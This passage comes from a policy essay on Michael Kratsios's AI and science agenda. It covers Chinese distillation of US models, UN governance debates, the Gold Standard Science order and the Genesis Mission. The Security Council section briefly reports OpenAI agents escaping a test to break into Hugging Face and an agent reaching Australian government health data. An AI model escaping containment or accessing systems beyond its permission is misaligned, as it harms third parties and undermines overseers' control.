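Kratsios's main contribution to the protection half was a memo on distillation that he sent to the heads of federal agencies on April 23, 2026. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong AI model and trains another model on the answers, which need not involve breaking into anyone's computers. Kratsios accused "foreign entities, principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American frontier models, using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection. According to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), the resulting models did not fully match the originals but performed about as well on some tests and cost less. Kratsios also warned that distillation could strip out a model's safety measures.

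Kratsios cited information held by the government, but most of the public evidence came from the companies that said they were victims. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, recounts that Anthropic had counted 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts and that Google had described an attack involving 100,000 queries. Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. This helps explain why Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared detection to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", in an interview with O'Brien (2026), in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record did not yet show how much any particular Chinese lab depended on distillation.

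The memo committed the government to share intelligence with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, but it imposed no penalties. Uren thought the steps reasonable but inadequate, and complained that the memo ignored export controls on chips, which he considered the most effective tool available. As evidence he cited DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that delayed its V4 model after failing to train it on Huawei chips and then returned to Nvidia's. He suspected that the White House wanted to avoid a fight over chips just before Trump met Xi Jinping.

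The day after the memo, a spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the allegations "groundless". The dispute grew in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3 and American officials accused it of copying Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Kratsios wrote on X that legitimate distillation played "a vital role" in open innovation, but that covert, large-scale distillation to steal American technology was unacceptable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). His distinction depends on permission and concealment rather than on the technique, which is sensible because American companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

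China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest Chinese answer in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said that Washington had no evidence and was applying a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models, though it gave no evidence for this. It also argued that Chinese models now follow American ones too quickly for copying to explain them. This somewhat weakens the claim that Kimi K3 was simply a copy of Fable. But a short gap doesn't rule out distillation, because a developer can distil several older models over a long period or add distilled data late in training.

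On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency made a much more specific accusation, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI and listing the American models they said each had targeted. They called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' approach. They were more careful about the Chinese state's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out. China's embassy again dismissed the accusations. The claim about "the core" is the hardest for outsiders to check, because it depends on how much of a model's ability came from distillation rather than the company's own research.

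### American companies choose Chinese models

By the adoption standard, American AI appears to be losing some ground at home. In July 2026 Axios reported that American companies were increasingly choosing cheaper Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi, though it gave no figures for the size of the shift. The reported trend still counts against Kratsios's claim in New Delhi that American AI services were more capable and cost-effective "for nearly every application".

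It also counts against Kratsios's prediction in the April memo that foreign developers who relied on distillation were building on "fragile foundations" and should have little confidence in their models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Some American companies are evidently confident enough in these models to build products on them. Kimi K3 performed well below other frontier models in a joint British and American test of cyber capabilities, but that may not matter to a company that wants a cheap coding assistant.

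The coding tool Cursor shows how hard adoption is to measure. O'Brien reported that its American maker has acknowledged building a version on one of Moonshot's models. If that version runs in an American data centre on Nvidia chips, the United States supplies every layer of the stack except the model. Kratsios could call this a partial success, though he told Boorstin that he wanted the world to use American technology "and not the technology from our adversaries".

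Axios reports that the administration has considered putting Chinese AI labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would in effect bar Americans from using their models without a licence. That would probably raise the American share of the market, but it could also slow AI adoption by raising costs for the startups Kratsios wants to help. China's Ministry of Commerce says nearly 200 American startups have asked Washington not to cut off their access. Better American open models would avoid this trade-off, but someone would have to fund them.

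### Two speeches to the Security Council

Kratsios has twice told the UN Security Council that the United States will not accept global governance of AI. On September 24, 2025, he said that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose such governance and would work with like-minded countries instead, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. According to CSIS, he listed existential risk as an "ideological fixation", along with social equity and climate "catastrophism".

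He gave his reasons more fully in India, where he said governance "must be local" because rules should fit the needs of particular people. He argued that central control in the name of safety could make it easier to use AI for tyranny, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts out developing countries. He also warned that fear could hold back AI as it had nuclear power, which for decades fell far short of its promise.

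UN Secretary-General António Guterres had argued the opposite at the 2025 meeting. He asked for coherent global rules, a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without human control, protection against AI-generated deception, and help for countries that lack computing power and skills. He said the world had managed dangerous technologies before, citing nuclear arms control and aviation safety. Aviation is an especially good example because Kratsios uses the FAA as a model of sector-specific regulation. The FAA certifies American aircraft itself, but under minimum standards that countries agree through a UN agency, which shows that common standards can exist without central control.

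Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told the same meeting that scientists did not know how to make the most advanced AI reliably follow instructions. He added that countries that distrust each other would need technical ways to verify any agreement. The need for verification is a better objection to a treaty than the one about bureaucrats, because a treaty that China could break undetected might restrain only the countries that kept to it.

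The Council met again on September 23, 2026, for its first session devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they took about 17,600 actions over five days. On the day of the session, Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into health statistics held by the Australian government, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026). Local governance doesn't help much here, because Australia can secure its databases but has no authority over how a company in San Francisco tests its models.

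Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. He was still rejecting global governance, but his wording left room for talks. The United States had also endorsed the nonbinding declaration at the Delhi summit, which Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation. China called for shared global governance. It has reasons to prefer the UN, where it has a Security Council veto, to groups of like-minded countries that would probably leave it out.

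Bengio now called the dangers "real and imminent" and asked for licensing of frontier AI, a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. He rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to race: they had said they would slow down if they could, and "They can." The company heads mostly wanted narrower measures, described in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026):

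- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, rapid incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing news of threats.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify commitments and common tests for dangerous models.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested making companies share full records of what their agents do. He was the closest to Kratsios in other ways, since he warned against narratives based on fear and wanted more open-source AI.

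Few of these proposals would put a UN bureaucracy in charge of AI, and some are close to what the US government already does, though Kratsios could reasonably suspect that large companies would shape common standards to suit themselves. That same week, the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents outside any UN body. Nothing public credits Kratsios with the deal, but it fits his preference for agreements between governments. It does little for other countries, however. The next time an American company's agent gets into an Australian database, Australia will still depend on the company or Washington to tell it.

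## Gold standard science and the plan to remake federal research

In his 2025 letter, Trump also told Kratsios to revitalise American science. Kratsios gave his first full response in a speech on May 19, 2025, at the National Academy of Sciences, whose members are eminent researchers elected by existing members. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the National Academy of Sciences* (Kratsios, 2025), he argued that American science was slowing down and had lost the public's trust, and that more money would not fix either problem.

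### Slower progress and lost trust

As evidence of the slowdown, Kratsios cited studies finding that papers and patents have become less disruptive since 1980. A paper is considered disruptive if later researchers cite it without also citing the older work it built on. He also said that biomedical budgets had soared since the 1990s while new drug approvals had flatlined or declined. The trend in approvals depends on the starting year. The FDA approved 53 new drugs in 1996, a record at the time, far fewer in most years of the 2000s, and 50 in 2024.

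His longer report of July 2026, *Science: A New Golden Age* (Kratsios, 2026), uses a better measure, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research. It says this number has fallen eighty-fold since 1950, halving about every nine years. But an eighty-fold fall at that rate takes only 57 years, so the figures fit the period up to about 2007 and provide little evidence about the years since. The report's figures for computer chips are more persuasive. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

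When discussing trust, Kratsios gave the academy two examples. One was a 2009 paper in *Nature* that promised a new approach to Alzheimer's disease. Other researchers had shown by 2012 that its results could not be reproduced, but the journal did not retract it until December 2023, when it had more than 800 citations. The other was school closures during the pandemic, which he blamed on experts who closed ranks and ignored uncertainty.

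The Alzheimer's case supports his remedy well, because earlier attention to the failed replications could have saved years of work. The school closures are a weaker example, because how much schooling to give up to reduce infections is partly a question of values, which better research methods can't settle. Kratsios also told the academy, without mentioning any uncertainty, that children were not significant spreaders of the virus, although the evidence varied with the child's age and the variant.

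He called diversity, equity and inclusion programmes an "existential threat" to diversity of thought, and complained that NASA had until recently required research proposals to include plans for "inclusion goals". He wanted to direct public money to clear national priorities, use more prizes and partnerships, cut paperwork, and hold research to what he called gold standard science.

### The nine standards and who enforces them

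Four days later Trump signed an executive order, published as the Federal Register's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). It requires agencies to conduct and manage science that is:

- reproducible
- transparent
- communicative of error and uncertainty
- collaborative and interdisciplinary
- skeptical of its findings and assumptions
- structured so that evidence could prove its hypotheses false
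- subject to unbiased peer review
- accepting of negative results
- free of conflicts of interest

Few scientists would object to any of these. The order's more contentious rules concern how agencies use science in their decisions. Officials must publish the data and models behind influential findings, weigh all the relevant evidence, and avoid relying on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios unless the law requires them or they are otherwise pertinent. One of the order's examples is a fisheries agency that used a worst-case forecast for the North Atlantic right whale even though the agency thought the forecast was very likely wrong. A federal appeals court overturned the agency's opinion.

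Under the order, each agency head names a "senior appointee" to run the process for judging alleged breaches. This person must be a presidential appointee, someone acting in such a post, or a senior executive from outside the career civil service. The appointee can have scientific information corrected and can refer employees for discipline if they also broke agency policy. The appointee may consult officials with scientific expertise when setting up the process but does not have to. Agency heads decide whether the order applies to military, foreign and security matters.

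Kratsios issued the accompanying guidance on June 23. In it, OSTP (2025) tells agencies to fund replication studies, encourage researchers to register their methods in advance, and support "adversarial collaborations", in which scientists who disagree design a test together. Agencies must also develop ways to measure whether they meet the standards and report to OSTP every year. OSTP also suggests using AI to check methods and detect bias in peer review. The guidance's instructions for carrying out the order add no scientific check on the senior appointee.

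It also sets a strict standard for reproducibility, which it defines as independent researchers reaching consistent results by several methods. The National Academies define it as getting the same result again from the same data and code, which is much easier. A study of an oil spill can meet the National Academies' definition but not the stricter one, because researchers can't arrange another spill.

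### How a study would pass through the rules

Suppose the Environmental Protection Agency follows 60,000 people for 20 years and finds that those with a certain solvent in their drinking water are 30 percent more likely to get kidney cancer. The margin of error runs from 5 to 60 percent. (The study and its numbers are invented.)

Under the guidance, the researchers should have stated their hypothesis in advance and disclosed any conflicts of interest. They should also report negative results, such as finding no link to liver cancer. If the agency wants to use the study to limit the solvent, it has to publish as much of the data and code as privacy law allows, though the law may prevent it from releasing much of the data from medical records.

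The agency must then carry the uncertainty through to its conclusions. If the exposed population has 1,000 kidney cancers a year, the solvent would account for about 230 of them, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 375. The agency should not assume that everyone drinks the most contaminated water, and it should weigh the study alongside animal experiments and other surveys.

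So far the rules would probably improve the decision. But the solvent's manufacturer might complain that nobody has replicated the study, which would be true because a replication would take another 20 years. The senior appointee could reply that the other evidence supports the finding, or could decide that the finding falls short of the gold standard and require a correction. The executive order allows either response, and it gives the scientists no right to challenge the decision in court. If the agency then dropped the limit, someone could sue under ordinary administrative law, but probably only after a long delay.

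### The case against the order, and Kratsios's answer

Critics worry most that political appointees will apply the standards selectively. *Trump's Executive Order Puts Science Under the Thumb of Politics* (Barbati-Dajches, 2025), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the order a "smoke screen" for a political agenda. That claim about motives is hard to prove, but the objection doesn't depend on it. Almost no study fully meets all nine standards, so an appointee who dislikes a finding can nearly always identify a fault in it and ignore similar faults in work that supports the administration.

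Seven experts on research integrity, including the editor of *Nature*, made a more constructive version of this argument in *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science* (Lupia, Goodman and colleagues, 2025). They welcomed much of the guidance but pointed out that the studies linking smoking to lung cancer might each fail some of the standards, even though together they leave no real doubt. They wanted agencies to apply the standards mainly to findings on which several kinds of study converge, and to hold critics of a finding to the same standards as the researchers who reported it.

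The order has some protection against abuse, but it depends on the appointees it is meant to restrain. The requirement to weigh all the evidence should stop an appointee from rejecting a well-supported conclusion because of one flawed study. *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, from CEI, a free-market think tank that supports the order, also highlights its instruction to protect employees who hold dissenting scientific views.

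When Kratsios announced the guidance, he said that federal science "must be beyond reproach" at a time of heightened public scrutiny (OSTP, 2025). The order's evidence on trust is incomplete. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, noted in *Executive Order 'Restoring Gold Standard Science'* (2025) that confidence in scientists was lower than before the pandemic but had recently risen.

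Kratsios came closer to answering the political objection in his 2026 report. He argued that elected officials should decide what the public pays for, while federally funded scientists remain free to design and carry out the work. This division is sensible, and most critics could probably accept it. But the order violates it by letting a political appointee rule on whether a finding is sound as well as on which questions deserve money. An independent scientific panel for disputed findings would fit Kratsios's principle better.

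The first results were mostly plans. The Department of Energy's *Gold Standard Science* sets out how the department will apply all nine standards. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research, started an agency-wide programme of replication studies. In August 2025 Trump signed another order, which put political appointees in charge of reviewing federal grants and asked for a commitment to gold standard science in research awards. This extended the appointees' role from the government's own findings to who gets funded. None of these steps shows how an appointee would rule on an inconvenient result.

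### A successor to Vannevar Bush's report

Kratsios sent Trump *Science: A New Golden Age* on July 21, 2026, in reply to the president's letter. He modelled it on Vannevar Bush's 1945 report, *Science: The Endless Frontier*, which led to the creation of the National Science Foundation (NSF).

The report keeps Bush's principle that government should pay for valuable research that private investors won't fund, but argues that the system built on it is out of date. In 1945 the federal government dominated research funding, but American companies now spend around $700 billion a year on research and development, more than three times as much as government and higher education together. The report also rejects the "linear model" associated with Bush, in which industry turns university discoveries into products, because engineering problems now raise scientific questions as often as science solves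 engineering problems.

Kratsios also cites Bush in support of political accountability. Bush did want his foundation to answer to the president and Congress, but he also wanted a board of outsiders to choose its director. President Truman vetoed a bill with a similar structure in 1947 because it gave him too little control.

Much of the report follows an imaginary young scientist trying to get a grant. She spends two to four months on the proposal, and for some grants the wait for an answer can reach 20 months. If she succeeds, her university takes a large share of the money for overheads, and she faces some of the 270 or more requirements the government added to research grants between 1991 and January 2025. By 2008 the average age of scientists leading NIH grants was 51, up from 39 in 1980. The gold standard rules add more requirements, such as data-sharing plans and fuller disclosures,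 though under the guidance agencies are supposed to keep the burden small.

The report's main proposals would change how agencies choose what to fund. Panels of reviewers tend to favour proposals that nobody dislikes. If four reviewers each give one proposal 7 out of 10, it beats another that gets 10, 9, 4 and 3. With a "golden ticket", a reviewer who thought the second proposal was outstanding could fund it anyway. Kratsios also wants prizes that pay only for results, "regranting", in which scientists receive money to pass on to others, and fast grants, for which he cites a private programme that made decisions in 48 hours.

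He would also fund people rather than projects. His best evidence comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder that gives selected scientists about $10 million over seven years, or about $1.4 million a year, and tolerates early failures. Researchers found that these scientists produced high-impact papers at nearly twice the rate of similarly accomplished scientists with federal funding. But a standard NIH grant is typically about $250,000 a year. Federally funded scientists often hold more than one grant, but the difference in results may still reflect larger grants as much as greater freedom. That would weaken Kratsios's view that money is not the main problem.

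The report recommends temporary teams of professional scientists and engineers for projects too big for a university laboratory and too unprofitable for a company, such as mapping the wiring of a mammal's brain. NSF has already started such a programme, called X-Labs.

Perhaps the best idea in the report is a "metascience" unit in every science agency, with the power to run experiments on how the agency funds research. NIH, for instance, could randomly assign golden tickets to some of its panels, compare the results years later, and stop using the tickets if they proved useless.

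The report is less consistent about foreign students. It says that relying on them sidelines Americans, but it also says that the United States trains them at great expense and then loses them to other countries, which is a reason to help them stay.

None of this binds Congress or the universities. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026) judged that the report and the budget memo issued with it could still disrupt the government's choice of which scientists, research groups and projects to fund.

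### AI and the Genesis Mission

Kratsios expects AI to speed up every stage of research, but not to fix its institutions. AI can't make cells divide faster, and it makes it easy to produce more papers and grant applications than anyone can review. According to his report, submissions to leading AI conferences have risen by as much as 60 percent in one year.

He wants AI to do much of the checking too. AI agents would read a paper, rebuild its software, rerun the analysis and compare the results with the paper's claims. This should catch many computational errors. It would be less useful against papers like the 2009 Alzheimer's study, whose problems began in the laboratory, so someone would still have to pay to repeat experiments. Some of the report's other ideas are much more speculative, such as a market in which AI agents post bounties for experiments and hire robotic laboratories to run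 them.

The largest practical effort is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy runs it and is connecting supercomputers, AI models, scientific instruments and data from its 17 national laboratories. A team looking for a better battery material could use a model to generate thousands of candidates, test the most promising in a robotic laboratory, and use the results to improve the next round. Bringing a new material into use can take 20 years, and Kratsios's report says such a loop could cut that time by a factor of ten.

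On July 22, 2026, OSTP brought in other agencies, including NSF, NASA and the health and defence departments. Kratsios put the total commitments at more than $5 billion in his *Statement before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (Kratsios, 2026). Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, counted 278 projects. Kratsios's statement doesn't separate new money from money agencies would have spent on AI research anyway.

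The mission's goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. That requires growth of about 7 percent a year, but according to Kratsios's own report, research productivity in computer chips has been falling by 7 percent a year. It will be hard to tell whether the mission has succeeded without an agreed measure of productivity. The number of papers published would be a poor measure, since AI can produce any number of them. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?* (2026) predicts that the public will judge the mission by new cures, products and opportunities in their own communities.

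More money followed on October 8, at a White House summit named after Kratsios's report. AIP's *The Week of Oct 12, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, describes initiatives worth $6 billion:

- Eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in computing credits and AI tools for the Genesis Mission, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from the chipmaker AMD and $200 million from OpenAI.
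- The Department of Energy announced a $100 million fellowship programme for four-year doctorates that combine AI with science or engineering.
- The package also included experiments with peer review and other ways of funding research, which Kratsios had recommended in July.

According to IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026), the package also covered quantum computing, nuclear-powered space exploration and biomedical science.

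The title of the White House's *Trump Administration Announces the Most Ambitious Set of Science Initiatives This Century* (2026) is wrong if judged by size alone, since the 2009 stimulus law gave NIH alone about $10 billion. About 40 percent of the new total is company credits and tools rather than cash. These will help scientists who need computing power, but labs can't use them to pay a technician or buy a microscope. They also get researchers used to the donors' products, which fits Kratsios's aim of spreading American AI.

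### A smaller budget

On the day he announced the $5 billion, Kratsios also discussed research priorities for 2027 with the House science committee. In his written statement, he called his recommendations "bipartisan and nonpartisan" and asked Congress to put them into law, but he gave no figures for the overall research budget. When lawmakers pressed him about cuts, he said total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*.

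Total federal research spending can hide large differences between its parts. The government spends about $200 billion a year on research and development, roughly half of it on defence, and much of the defence half goes on developing and testing weapons. If, hypothetically, defence research rose by 10 percent and civilian research fell by 20 percent, the total would fall by only 5 percent. Basic research could do better or worse than either. For 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut NSF, which mostly funds basic research at universities, by more than half, but Congress cut it by only a few percent.

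Kratsios's best defence of a smaller budget is that private money has changed what the government needs to do. He told the National Academy that growing private funding makes it easier for agencies to focus on basic research. But most of industry's spending has historically gone on late-stage product development. The gap between industry and government spending is much smaller for basic research, and his report says only that business now "rivals" the government as a funder of it. In the speech, he compared industry's spending on basic research with what the government funds at universities, which leaves out the government's own laboratories.

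Companies also choose different subjects. A drug company may pay for basic research on a protein it hopes to target, but it has little reason to study the ecology of a river or build a public database for its competitors. Kratsios accepts this point in his report. It is a reason to move federal money from product development to basic research, as he asks agencies to do in his latest budget memo, but not to spend less on basic research.

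Kratsios also told the academy that it is far worse to spend more on the wrong things than less on the right ones. That argument could justify a cut if the government knew which spending was wrong. According to his report, federally funded science still gives taxpayers a high return, and agencies have "no systematic framework" for finding where their money does the most good. The metascience units are meant to help provide one, but their experiments would take years, and the cuts he described to the committee were due in 2027.
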